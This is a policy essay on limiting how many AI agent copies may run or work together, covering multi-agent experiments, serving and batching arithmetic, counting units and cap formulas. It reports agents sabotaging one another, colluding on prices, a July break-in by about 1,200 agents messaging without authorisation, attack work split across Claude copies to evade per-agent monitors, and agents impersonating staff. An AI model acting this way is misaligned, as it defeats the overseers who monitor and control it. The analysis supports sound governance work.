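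Anthropic also tested larger teams on a task closer to the harm people fear, finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using Claude Mythos Preview, a team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws over 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million. Separate agents, each with its own section of code, found 21 over 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Roughly half of the team's finds came from code that the separate agents weren't told to search, and the rates were similar in the code that both searched. Sharing a forum therefore didn't help the agents find many more flaws per token in the same code, but it did let them specialise, build themselves tools and move to where flaws were easiest to find.

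Anderson thinks teamwork helps real attacks more than this experiment suggests, because a team can take more actions before defenders respond and can combine weaknesses that different agents have found. That seems right, though he has no measurements to support it.

Dividing up a task can also hide its purpose. Anderson describes a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces and hand them to other copies. No copy received enough information to identify the attack. A group cap wouldn't reliably prevent this, since the hackers could have run the pieces one after another, each in a fresh context. Detecting it requires monitoring across copies, and Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that examine one agent at a time fail.

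Fleets of AI personas could also join online communities and fake public agreement, according to an announcement from City St George's, University of London, about a policy article by Andrea Baronchelli and others. The personas would have to act in concert, but their operator could direct them all with ordinary software, so they might never exchange a message. A group cap would miss them if it counted only agents in direct contact. Counting all agents on a shared task would cover them, if anyone could identify the task.

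Groups also lose information when it is divided among their members. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice, and each agent also held private facts that together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36%. A team may therefore do something harmful even though one of its members knew enough to prevent it.

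### Can people keep track of the agents?

Davenport sets his limit at roughly ten agents because he thinks agents need a person overseeing them to keep their behaviour good and accurate, and that even a group of people couldn't follow more than that. He quotes a Google DeepMind paper that draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people govern shared resources. According to that paper, the success of shared governance depends more on ease of monitoring than on anything else. The DeepMind researchers hope that agents will monitor one another, but admit that nobody yet knows how. Davenport concludes that people must do the monitoring, so the groups must be small.

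The number of possible pairs supports his argument. A supervisor who spent one minute on each pair would need 45 minutes for ten agents and about 12,000 hours for 1,200. But not every pair communicates, and written messages leave a record. Davenport puts the traffic in the July incident at 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person could skim them all in about 194 hours, or five working weeks. That is fast enough for an investigation but much too slow to stop an attack, so anyone supervising a group of this size needs software to select what a person should review.

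Davenport gives no experiment in support of ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar number from tests on building web applications, in which the tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. This is a reason to keep such teams small to save money, but it doesn't show how many agents a person can follow.

Anthropic has run a team about a hundred times larger than Davenport would allow. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, the task of writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. An earlier proof had taken dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. The new team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long,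 but it also had a newer model, a list of 59 intermediate steps and 47 results from the first proof. The result therefore shows that a very large team can succeed at such a task, but not that its size was an advantage.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. Software checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all of the team's actions. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. Most importantly, they wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step, so nobody had to follow 1,000 agents to find out whether the proof was correct.

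This is a good answer to Davenport for work that a computer can check, but most work can't be checked that way, and a correct result doesn't prove good conduct. In Davenport's own example, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Anyone can check the proof, but even OpenAI couldn't fully reconstruct how its agents had reached it, or rule out that they had accessed the data of a human researcher who was close to a solution.

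OpenAI nevertheless holds that "agent communication is not problematic behavior on its own". It trains and sells systems in which agents on the same task talk to one another, and it blames the July incident on agents with different tasks that found their own way to collaborate. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view, but the evidence from ordinary teams supports it.

OpenAI also says the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on those tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after using knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors, so the system it had in July might have done less well. Even so, a day's warning is far more than any human reviewer could have given by reading messages as they arrived.

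### Whether group size is the right thing to limit

If size were the main cause of harm, the larger groups should have done worse.

| Group | Contact between agents | Oversight and limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents rewriting one program (Anthropic) | None at first, but a shared machine | Power to interfere with one another's work | Sabotage, then often a truce with newer models |
| 3 to 8 agents setting prices (Anthropic) | A private channel, or only public prices | Freedom to set any price | Collusion |
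| 45 agents looking for flaws (Anthropic) | A shared forum | A separate machine for each agent, and a judge for the findings | 266 flaws found |
| 1,000 agents proving a theorem (Martin and colleagues) | A shared database and one lead | No internet, and checks on every action | A finished proof |
| About 1,200 agents in the July incident (OpenAI) | Unauthorised messages | Reasoning monitors not running | A break-in |

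The two largest groups were almost the same size but had very different outcomes, and some of the smallest groups behaved badly. These cases also differ in model, task and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Kim and colleagues found in a more controlled comparison that the number of agents had no significant effect of its own on performance. But their teams had at most four agents, so the result is little evidence about groups of a thousand, and they measured task success, not safety.

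The number of agents affects results in some experiments. When Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a game, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the shared program fell as the teams grew, steeply so with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided this problem mostly by not editing one another's files, while Sonnet 5 shared files and still got its changes accepted. The group size that agents can handle evidently varies by model, so legislators who set a fixed cap would soon have to revise it. How agents are organised also matters. Lattimer and colleagues improved results by up to 13 percentage points by changing how the same ten agents worked together.

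A limit on group size also assumes that someone puts the group together. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, are more worried about agents with different owners that meet while trading, negotiating or competing. They compare these agents to a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a full catch, so fewer captains will want to turn back the next day. They argue that good behaviour by each agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour by the collective, and that some agents will always have bad aims. They want as much effort to go into the rules and incentives around agents as into training them.

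Their essay relies on analogy, but experimental evidence suggests the same conclusion. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four everyday situations in which people share something such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group got a worse result when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams also stalled as they grew. Some changes helped without reducing the number of agents. Agents that shared a budget did better with a designated leader and clear priorities, and agents ordering food did better when they were prevented from ordering until they had read their messages.

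A developer would usually do better to control which agents can communicate, what they have permission to do, and who or what monitors them than to limit the size of the group. A limit on group size is most useful as a backstop if monitoring fails, because ten agents in contact can do less damage than a thousand, and a bad idea can reach only nine others. This is a good reason to set a strict cap for agents with internet access and little monitoring, and a much looser one for agents in a well-monitored sandbox.

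A cap on how many copies may work together can fail if it counts only the copies running at one moment. One copy can leave a written message for a later one, so copies that never run at the same time can still work together. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 coordinating with agents in other test runs. To enforce a cap of ten, a developer would have to count every copy that can read or write the group's messages, including those that start after the first ten have stopped.

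## Choosing what to count

A rule that limits copies must define a copy in terms a provider can measure. The obvious definition is a running stream of work with its own context, but a rule could instead count the replicas that serve those streams, the agents that customers build from them, the tokens they produce, or the operations or chip-hours they use. For one company on one day, these counts can differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, mainly because providers serve many users from the same chips.

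### How one replica serves many copies

Engineers call the technique batching. It works like this:

1. A request arrives, and the chips read its whole text in parallel. They keep the intermediate results in memory so that they don't have to compute them again.
2. The chips then write the answer one token at a time. For every token they have to fetch weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, from a firm that studies the chip industry, put the load at about 21 gigabytes per token for GLM-5, a large open-weight model.
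3. Once the chips have fetched the weights, they can use them for many requests. Each pass through the model produces one new token for every request in the batch.
4. When one answer ends, another request takes its place in the next pass.

A bigger batch makes each token cheaper but slower. In one set of tests by SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200, which means the chip served roughly 300 times fewer users at once. The TileRT software goes further, giving a whole eight-chip server to a single request and reaching almost 500 tokens a second.

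Even on one machine, streams place different loads on the hardware. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fairly short request took 8 milliseconds per token when it ran alone and 14.4 milliseconds per token when it shared the chips with two requests that each had a context of 128,000 tokens.

Some models need very large batches to run efficiently. The Chinese developer DeepSeek divides each layer of its V3 and R1 models into 256 main "experts", and each token uses eight of them. In a batch of 32 requests, the average expert would therefore process only one token. DeepSeek needs thousands of simultaneous requests to keep its chips busy.

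An agent that is waiting for a tool or a person has no token to compute, so it isn't in the batch and uses almost no chip time. Its context still takes up memory, though the provider can move it to cheaper storage, or delete it and recompute it later. Agents spend most of their time waiting. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 coding sessions by 43 developers. The model was generating text for 3.3% of the time that sessions were open, and people's pauses took up 92%. While an agent was working on a request, the model was generating text for 41% of the time, and tools took up the rest.

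The developers in that sample were logging their own work, and a few sessions left open for days dominate the average. But Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 35,037 sessions of a commercial coding agent, where the median session had a model or tool running for 20% of its lifetime. They want serving systems to treat "waiting" as a third state, separate from running and finished. Anyone who drafts a cap needs the same third state, and has to decide whether waiting sessions count toward the limit.

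### One system, several counts

DeepSeek published unusually full figures for one day at the end of February 2025, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. Over 24 hours the two models wrote 168 billion tokens, at an average of 20 to 22 tokens a second for each stream. They ran on an average of 226.75 nodes, or servers, with eight chips each. The number of simultaneous streams follows from these figures:

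- 168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds = 1.94 million tokens a second
- 1.94 million ÷ 21 tokens a second per stream = about 93,000 streams
- 93,000 ÷ 226.75 nodes = about 410 streams per node

The node figure averages two kinds of machine, because DeepSeek reads prompts on one set of nodes and writes answers on another. Each writing node produced about 14,800 tokens a second, so around 131 nodes were writing, with about 700 streams on each. That rate is believable, since SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 tokens a second per node from an open-source version on similar chips. Each unit of 18 writing nodes holds one full set of weights, which makes about seven replicas for writing. There are another 24 smaller units for reading.

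The calculation is an example of Little's law, a result from the theory of queues. In any system that isn't steadily filling up or emptying,

average number running = arrival rate × average duration.

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a commercial workload with an average answer of 2,100 tokens. The first token takes 0.9 seconds to appear and the rest come every 34.8 milliseconds, so the answer takes about 74 seconds. If 500 such requests arrived every second, 500 × 74 = 37,000 would be running at any moment. The same calculation works for DeepSeek if tokens are treated as the arrivals, with 1.94 million a second and each taking 1/21 of a second to write.

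Little's law gives an average, but a cap applies at every moment. DeepSeek used 278 nodes at its peak, which would mean about 114,000 streams if each node carried its usual load. A company with this traffic would average fewer than 100,000 streams but exceed a cap of 100,000 at the busiest time of day. DeepSeek also combined its two models in these figures, so nobody outside the company could check a separate cap on each.

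The total for the same system varies greatly with the unit counted. The last three rows of the table assume that all 93,000 streams belonged to coding agents that behaved as Zhu and colleagues recorded.

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Replicas that write answers | About 7 |
| Eight-chip nodes | 227 |
| Streams writing at one moment | About 93,000 |
| Agents busy with a request | About 230,000 |
| Open agent sessions, if no pause counts for more than an hour | About 640,000 |
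| All open agent sessions | About 2.8 million |

DeepSeek's figures cover its website, app and developer interface, where contexts averaged about 5,000 tokens. A typical step by one of the coding agents used a context of about 119,000 tokens, so the same chips could not have run 93,000 of those streams at once. The ratios between the rows matter more than the totals.

Newer public figures are larger but less informative. Traffic through Google's developer interface reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). DeepSeek's models read 3.6 tokens for every one they wrote. At that ratio, and with each copy writing 50 tokens a second, Google's traffic would mean about 2.3 million copies were running. At the coding agents' ratio of almost 300 to one, it would mean only 36,000. A regulator therefore can't work out the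 number of copies from a company's token total alone.

### Faster copies, longer thinking and helpers

A developer under a cap will try to get more out of each copy it's allowed. It could run each copy faster, let each think for longer, or let each start helpers. The unit the cap counts determines which of these it limits.

A provider can get around a cap on streams by running each copy faster. A copy that works twice as fast finishes each task in half the time, so by Little's law the same tasks need half as many streams. This can be expensive. Going by the SemiAnalysis figures, a provider could do the same work with a tenth of the streams but would need about thirty times as many chips, which would be worth paying for only if the cap was costing it a great deal. But better chips and software also raise speeds without this added expense, so a cap on streams allows more work over time even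 if nobody tries to evade it.

Longer thinking defeats a count of agents. A developer that runs fewer copies can spend more computation on each, and Ord offers a rough rule for what the extra computation is worth:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

Suppose a cap forces a laboratory to run one agent instead of a hundred, and the laboratory gives that agent a hundred times as much computation, an increase of two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). By Ord's rule, the agent would perform like one whose model had 10^(0.7 × 2), or about 25, times as much pre-training, which is the first and usually largest stage of training. The cap would therefore leave the laboratory with fewer but much better agents.

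Ord warns against relying too heavily on the formula. Extra inference helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving after a certain amount of computation. A developer can also use a thousand times the normal amount on one hard problem and nothing extra on easy ones, so an average is a poor guide to the most computation-intensive work under way. A cap on streams accounts for this variation better than a cap on agents, because an agent that thinks for a hundred times as long occupies its stream for a hundred times as long, and one that tries a hundred approaches at once needs a hundred streams.

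Subagents also make a count of agents unreliable. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* describes a test of serving systems that replays recorded coding sessions. Of the 393 sessions, 175 started subagents, and those sessions did so a median of four times. A test with 50 agents therefore sends the server a varying number of simultaneous requests, often more than 50. The firm excluded sessions with more than ten subagents running at once, so the number varies even more in ordinary use.

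### The units compared

| Unit | What it measures | Who can observe it | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas | Sets of weights loaded on chips | The provider | Build larger replicas that each serve more streams |
| Simultaneous streams | Copies reading or writing at one moment | The provider | Run each stream faster, or have many agents take turns |
| Agents | Loops of model and tools, including those that are waiting | Whoever runs the loop, often the customer | Present helpers as tools, or give one agent many tasks |
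| Tokens per second | Text that passes through the model | The provider, and each customer for its own use | Use a larger model that does more with each token |
| FLOP per second | Speed of computation | The chips' operator; outsiders can estimate a maximum from the number of chips | Use more efficient models, or integer arithmetic if the rule covers only floating-point operations |
| Chip-hours | Use of hardware over a period | The data centre's owner, and any cloud company that bills for it | Use faster chips, or do the work in short bursts |

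Outsiders learn the least about what the AI is doing from the units that are easiest to check. DeepSeek's service used about 43,500 chip-hours on the day for which it published figures, and an inspector could roughly confirm that from the number of chips in the building. But the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour can vary thirtyfold with batch size. Chip-hours also add up over time, so a monthly allowance that supports 1,000 copies around the clock could instead support 30,000 copies for one day.

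Agents come closest to what people worry about, but they are hard to count because a provider may see only a series of requests and have to guess which belong together. Zhu and colleagues got their data from logs that coding agents keep for their users, and SemiAnalysis relied on volunteers who sent their traffic through a recording system. A government could require customers to label each agent and its helpers, but customers who wanted to hide what they were running would have the most reason to mislabel them.

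A rule that counts tokens must specify which ones. DeepSeek's models wrote 168 billion tokens, read 266 billion fresh ones, and retrieved stored results for another 342 billion. The total is 168 billion, 434 billion or 776 billion, depending on which of these the rule includes. Counting only written tokens is simplest and follows the number of streams most closely, but it would count very little of the activity of a copy that reads millions of private messages and writes "yes" or "no" after each.

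Replicas are a poor unit to count for every harm discussed so far, since DeepSeek served many users with only about seven replicas. Counting them is more useful for security, because each loaded copy of the weights is another target for a thief.

A provider can also give some models more weight in its count. Featherless' *Concurrent Unit Limits* describes how the company, which hosts open models, sells access by the number of simultaneous requests. A request to a model with fewer than 16 billion parameters takes one unit of the customer's allowance, while one to a model with 70 billion or more usually takes four. The customer gets the units back when the request ends. Featherless chose these weights to share out its hardware, but a regulator could instead weight each model by how dangerous it is.

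### Counting everything that affects an output

Aguirre's proposed limit on inference applies to the computation behind each output. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define this computation through a "compute causal graph", which contains every digital computation whose result, if it changed, could change the output. The graph covers the model's work on the answer, its training and the preparation of its data. If another AI produced any of that material, the graph also includes that AI's computation, and it continues backwards in this way until it reaches a point where a person made a significant change. Excluding a computation requires a clear reason to believe that it had no effect.

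The limit itself applies to the inference compute rate:

inference compute rate = computation used to produce the next output ÷ time between the two outputs.

A model's training contributes to all its outputs but adds nothing new between one and the next, so it drops out of the rate.

Suppose each copy computes at a rate r. If a thousand copies each talk to a different stranger, nothing in one conversation can change another, so the rule treats them as a thousand systems, each with rate r. If the same copies share notes and one of them writes a joint report, any of the notes could change the report, so the rule treats them as one system with rate 1,000r. Copies that never communicate also count as one system if they attempt the same problem and software picks the best answer, because a better attempt by any of them could change the result.

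This measure suits a group cap well because it depends on influence, which is what makes teams dangerous, and because a developer can't evade it by giving the agents different names. But it can't serve as a total cap, since a million copies that each defraud one person would never exceed a rate of r.

It is also hard to apply. For a model that runs steadily, the appendix suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as a shortcut. With batching, the shortcut and the definition give very different answers. One of DeepSeek's 144-chip writing units served about 12,700 streams, so the shortcut would attribute the work of 12,700 conversations to each one. The definition would separate them, though perhaps not completely, because in some serving systems the other requests in a batch affect how the chips round numbers, and this occasionally changes a word.

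Someone also has to decide what counts as a significant change by a person. A company could pay people to edit a line in each message that passes between its agents and argue that the graph stops there. The appendix already excludes trained models that people try and discard. If the same exception applied to answers, a laboratory could have a person, rather than software, choose the best of a thousand answers and count only that one. A team could also cut its measured rate to a tenth by finishing in one hour and publishing after ten.

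The hardest problem is proving that copies are independent. Any agent with internet access might read something that another agent wrote, so a strict regulator would have to treat most agents as connected. A lenient regulator would accept a developer's word that its agents work separately, which is what OpenAI believed about its own agents before the Hugging Face break-in. Aguirre's test therefore works best as a legal standard for deciding which agents belong to a group, with access to shared messages and files as the practical evidence.

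### Which unit for which harm

The best unit for a cap meant to prevent a very large population of AIs is output tokens per second, added up across all capable models. This total equals the number of streams multiplied by their average speed, so a developer can't get around the cap by running copies faster. A rule could still count copies by setting a reference speed of 50 tokens per second and treating a stream that produces 500 as ten copies. Each model would need its own weight, because a token from a better model can do more. A model used mainly for reading would also need a limit on new input.

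For AI research, regulators should count the chip-hours a laboratory spends on developing AI, including its experiments. If they capped only the number of copies, the laboratory could use the freed chips to run more experiments. Short bursts of use matter less here because the danger comes from progress over months.

To limit fraud, a cap should count each customer's open conversations, including idle ones. Suppose a copy sends its victim twenty messages a day, of 200 tokens each. At 50 tokens a second, it writes for 80 seconds a day, so a single stream could handle more than a thousand victims in turn. A cap on simultaneous streams would hardly affect a criminal who works this way. For attacks that need only one success, a cap should limit each customer's total tokens over a week or a month, because the attacker can make the attempts one after another.

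To address harms that come from copies working together, a rule should count every agent with access to the group's messages and files over the course of the task, including helpers and waiting agents. This count is the hardest of these to make, and a developer can make it reliably only if it controls the channels its agents use to communicate.

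## Setting the number

Once regulators have chosen a unit, they could work out the number from how many copies people can supervise, from a ceiling on computation, or from how much harm society will accept. The worked examples below use invented figures unless the text names a source.

### From the capacity of reviewers

Suppose software flags suspicious actions and people decide what to do about each one. A developer should then run no more copies than its reviewers can keep up with:

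N ≤ R × c ÷ λ

The cap is N = Rc/λ, where N is the number of copies, R is the number of reviewers on duty, c is the number of cases each reviewer clears in an hour, and λ is the number of cases each copy raises in an hour of running. Fifty reviewers who each clear 20 cases an hour can handle 1,000 cases an hour. If each copy raises 0.5 cases an hour, the cap is 1,000 ÷ 0.5 = 2,000 copies.

Keeping fifty reviewers on duty day and night takes about 210 employees on forty-hour weeks. But at 40 copies per reviewer, even the low end of Li and Bye's estimate for frontier models, about 33 million agents, would require 825,000 reviewers on duty, or about 3.5 million employees.

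The formula also leaves the reviewers no spare capacity. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their cases will often arrive in bursts. Suppose a confusing web page doubles the number of cases for an hour. With 2,000 copies running, the reviewers end the hour 1,000 cases behind and never catch up, because new cases take all their time. With 1,600 copies, they end the hour 600 cases behind, but they can then clear 200 extra cases an hour and catch up in three hours.

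A bigger weakness is that the developer controls λ. If the developer makes the alarm less sensitive, so that each copy raises 0.05 cases an hour, the formula allows 20,000 copies, even though the copies behave no better. A regulator would need to set the alarm's sensitivity and test it with planted examples of bad behaviour.

Automated monitors allow a higher cap by dismissing most cases before a person sees them. If a monitor forwards one case in twenty, the same fifty reviewers can support 40,000 copies. But those copies raise 20,000 cases an hour. If one case in a hundred is harmful and the monitor dismisses a tenth of those, 20 harmful cases an hour never reach a reviewer.

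The monitors are AI models too, so one monitor for every ten copies would add 4,000 running copies to the 40,000. Counting them toward the cap gives the developer a reason to run fewer monitors, but if they are exempt, the developer could label ordinary working copies as monitors. One solution is to exempt only monitors that have no tools and can output only alerts. A monitor may still share blind spots with the copies it watches.

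### From a ceiling on computation

Aguirre's proposal already contains a number. Keep the Future Human would start the limit on inference at 10²⁰ FLOP per second for each AI system and let governments adjust it. Converting this into copies requires a model's active parameters, the weights it uses for each token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters:

- 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token × 50 tokens a second = 10¹³ FLOP per second for each copy
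- 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹³ = 10⁷, or ten million copies

This assumes that chips always run at their rated speed, but they run slower when generating text. DeepSeek's figures for one day in 2025 allow a rough correction. The company ran 93,000 streams on roughly 1,800 chips. If each chip counts as one H100, with a speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in total. At that rate, the ceiling would allow about 5 million streams. DeepSeek's models have 37 billion active parameters and generated about 21 tokens a second per stream, so the ceiling would allow 64 million streams at perfect efficiency. The service therefore achieved about 8% of the theoretical maximum, partly because many of its chips were processing prompts. At the same efficiency, the ten million copies in the example become about 800,000.

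The ceiling equals about 100,000 H100s. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Its owner could not use the whole site for one connected system, but could run fifteen separate systems there, each at the limit.

The ceiling is very loose as a cap on groups. If each of the 1,200 agents in the July break-in had run like the copy in this example, together they would have used 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about one eight-thousandth of the ceiling. That is also well below the 10¹⁸ at which Aguirre would require developers to report. To limit a team to ten copies, the ceiling would have to be 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a tenth of the speed of a single H100, so a regulator worried about small teams should count agents instead.

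But Aguirre chose the number to prevent runaway superintelligence, and it seems about right for that purpose. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 500 words a second, on 6% of its computing resources. Assuming four tokens for every three words and, again, 100 billion active parameters, those copies would need about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which would just exceed the limit if they worked as one system. At half the speed, they would fall under it by this estimate.

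The rule would also have to specify the precision of the arithmetic. Aguirre treats 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips as roughly equal to 1,000 H100s, but a B200 is ten times as fast only when it uses much less precise numbers.

### From a tolerated level of harm

The most direct method starts with the harm itself. Let H be the number of serious incidents a year that society will accept, and let p be the chance that one copy causes such an incident in an hour of running. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so

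N = H ÷ (8,760 × p).

Suppose a government will accept one serious incident every ten years (H = 0.1 per year), and experts put the chance that a copy causes one in any given hour (p) at one in a billion. The cap is then about 11,400 copies. If the true chance is ten times higher or lower, the cap should have been about 1,140 or 114,000.

The formula assumes that every copy adds the same risk, but some harms grow faster than the number of copies. If harm grows with the number of possible pairs of agents, for example, halving the copies cuts the harm by about three quarters.

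It's hard to measure a risk this small. After T copy-hours without a serious incident, a common statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the chance of one per copy-hour is below 3 ÷ T. Showing that the chance is below one in a billion would therefore take three billion copy-hours without a serious incident. With 200,000 copies running, that would take about 20 months. Developers usually replace their models sooner, and an old model's record is only weak evidence about a more capable one.

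Public incident reports don't help much in setting a cap, because they rarely include the total hours that all copies ran. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data. To turn these events into a rate, a regulator would need to know how long similar agents had run without trouble and how many near misses there are for each serious incident.

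Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents. This is good news about common fraud, but such polls would almost certainly miss a rare attack on a bank or a power company. For now, p would have to come mostly from expert judgement, and a regulator who used it should publish the whole range of experts' estimates.

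An explicit estimate also makes it possible to compare the expected harm with the benefits. If a serious incident costs $10 billion and p is one in a billion, each copy-hour has an expected cost of $10. A fee of $10 an hour would work better than a cap, because it would remove the copies that are worth least to their users. A cap makes more sense if harm rises steeply beyond some number of copies, or if underestimating p could be disastrous.

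### What a cap would cost users

Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users. Suppose a service has a billion users who each ask an average of three questions a day, and each answer takes eight seconds to write. By Little's law, the average number of streams running is

3 billion × 8 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 278,000.

If demand peaks at about 23% above average, as DeepSeek's did, meeting it at the busiest time of day takes 340,000 copies. A cap of 200,000 would leave more than a quarter of the day's questions unanswered, and about 40% at the peak. The cap of 2,000 from the reviewers' example would leave more than 99% unanswered. A government could not apply such a low cap to a popular chatbot, although it might apply it to agents that can take risky actions without approval.

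The provider would decide which users lost access. A coding agent that generates text for 41% of a working hour, the share Zhu and colleagues recorded, uses as much stream time in that hour as 185 of these answers, and its owner probably pays for it. People who use the free service would therefore lose access first, unless the rule reserved part of the cap for them. But the cap would not affect users while a shortage of chips kept the number of copies below it.

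A fixed cap would lose more economic output as models improved. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 LessWrong post, notes that a hundred million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be like doubling the country's workforce. A cap of 200,000 would allow 0.2% of that number. Today's agents are not that productive, but a government that kept the same cap until they were would give up a great deal of output.

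Cheaper models make the problem easier. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents. Many everyday questions don't need the most capable model, so if a cap covered only the most dangerous models, a provider could still serve most people with uncapped ones.

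### Different caps for different models and uses

Aguirre suggests tiered licences, requiring only notification for the least capable systems and quantitative safety guarantees for the most capable. He doesn't set a copy limit for each tier, but a regulator could. In this invented example, each copy counts at the reference speed of 50 tokens a second, and the limits apply separately to customers and to the developer's own staff.

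| What tests show the model can do | Cap for customers | Cap for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Gives little help with serious harm | None | None |
| Gives an expert substantial help with a serious attack | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Can carry out a serious attack, or most AI research, by itself | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Not yet tested | 0 | 100 |

Tests should decide the tier because a model's name, size and training compute go out of date. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a tier that began at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute would, after two years, miss models that reached the same capability with about 10²⁵ FLOP.

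A new model could start in the bottom row and earn a higher cap. If 100 copies run for 30 days without a serious incident, that adds up to 72,000 copy-hours and suggests a rate below one incident per 24,000 copy-hours. If the regulator then allows 1,000 copies, another month without a serious incident lowers the bound to about one per 240,000. But the first month's record can't show that this increase is safe, because at a rate of one per 24,000 copy-hours, 1,000 copies would cause about 30 incidents in their first month. The record also can't rule out a harm that appears only among large numbers of copies, or a model that behaves well until it has more freedom.

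Internal use should have a lower cap than customer use because developers' own copies do the AI research that could outpace oversight, and they may run with weaker safeguards, as OpenAI's did in July. Internal use can also grow very quickly. Epoch AI found in October that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling about every month. If the number of copies grew at the same rate, it would reach a cap of ten times current use in a little over three months. The rule should also forbid developers from transferring any of the customer cap to internal use.

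### How a fixed number goes out of date

Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. They think this may be because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year, and attributes the fall to market forces, better hardware and better algorithms.

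The number of tokens each chip produces grows by less than 13 times a year, because a company can also reach the same score more cheaply with a smaller model, less expensive chips or a lower profit margin. By Li's growth figures, each unit of raw computing capacity could run about 1.8 times (4.6 ÷ 2.6) as many agents after a year. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index behind this estimate, which includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

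Better software can raise output on installed chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimiser, Maxwell, made B200 chips serve a DeepSeek model at three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program. With more than a hundred sessions running, each user's work also ran twice as fast.

| What improves | Change in one year | Change in two years | Which cap it weakens |
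|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given benchmark score | 13 times lower | 169 times lower | A limit on spending |
| Compute needed for a given capability | About 3 times lower | About 9 times lower | A training-compute limit |
| Agents per unit of raw computing capacity | About 1.8 times higher | About 3.1 times higher | A limit on FLOP per second |
| Chip performance per dollar | About 1.5 times higher | About 2.2 times higher | A limit on spending |

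For a cap on copies, the reference speed corrects for faster copies, and repeating the capability tests corrects for more capable ones. A cap in FLOP per second has to be lowered regularly. If the number of agents that each unit of computing capacity can support grows 1.8 times every year, a regulator would have to cut the limit by about 14% each quarter to keep the total number of agents constant.

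Lowering a cap too fast would needlessly restrict use of the model. A regulator who cut a cap of 200,000 copies 13-fold each year would allow fewer than 1,200 after two years, even if each copy was no more dangerous than before. The 13-fold figure is more useful for estimating how long a cap on one model can delay attackers who could use another. If an attack needs $10 million of AI work today, the same work would cost about $59,000 in two years at that rate.

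A cap probably won't stop these efficiency gains. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of them, and nine needed almost no computation to test. Barnett adds that scarce computing power might push researchers towards methods that need less of it, so a strict cap could go out of date sooner.

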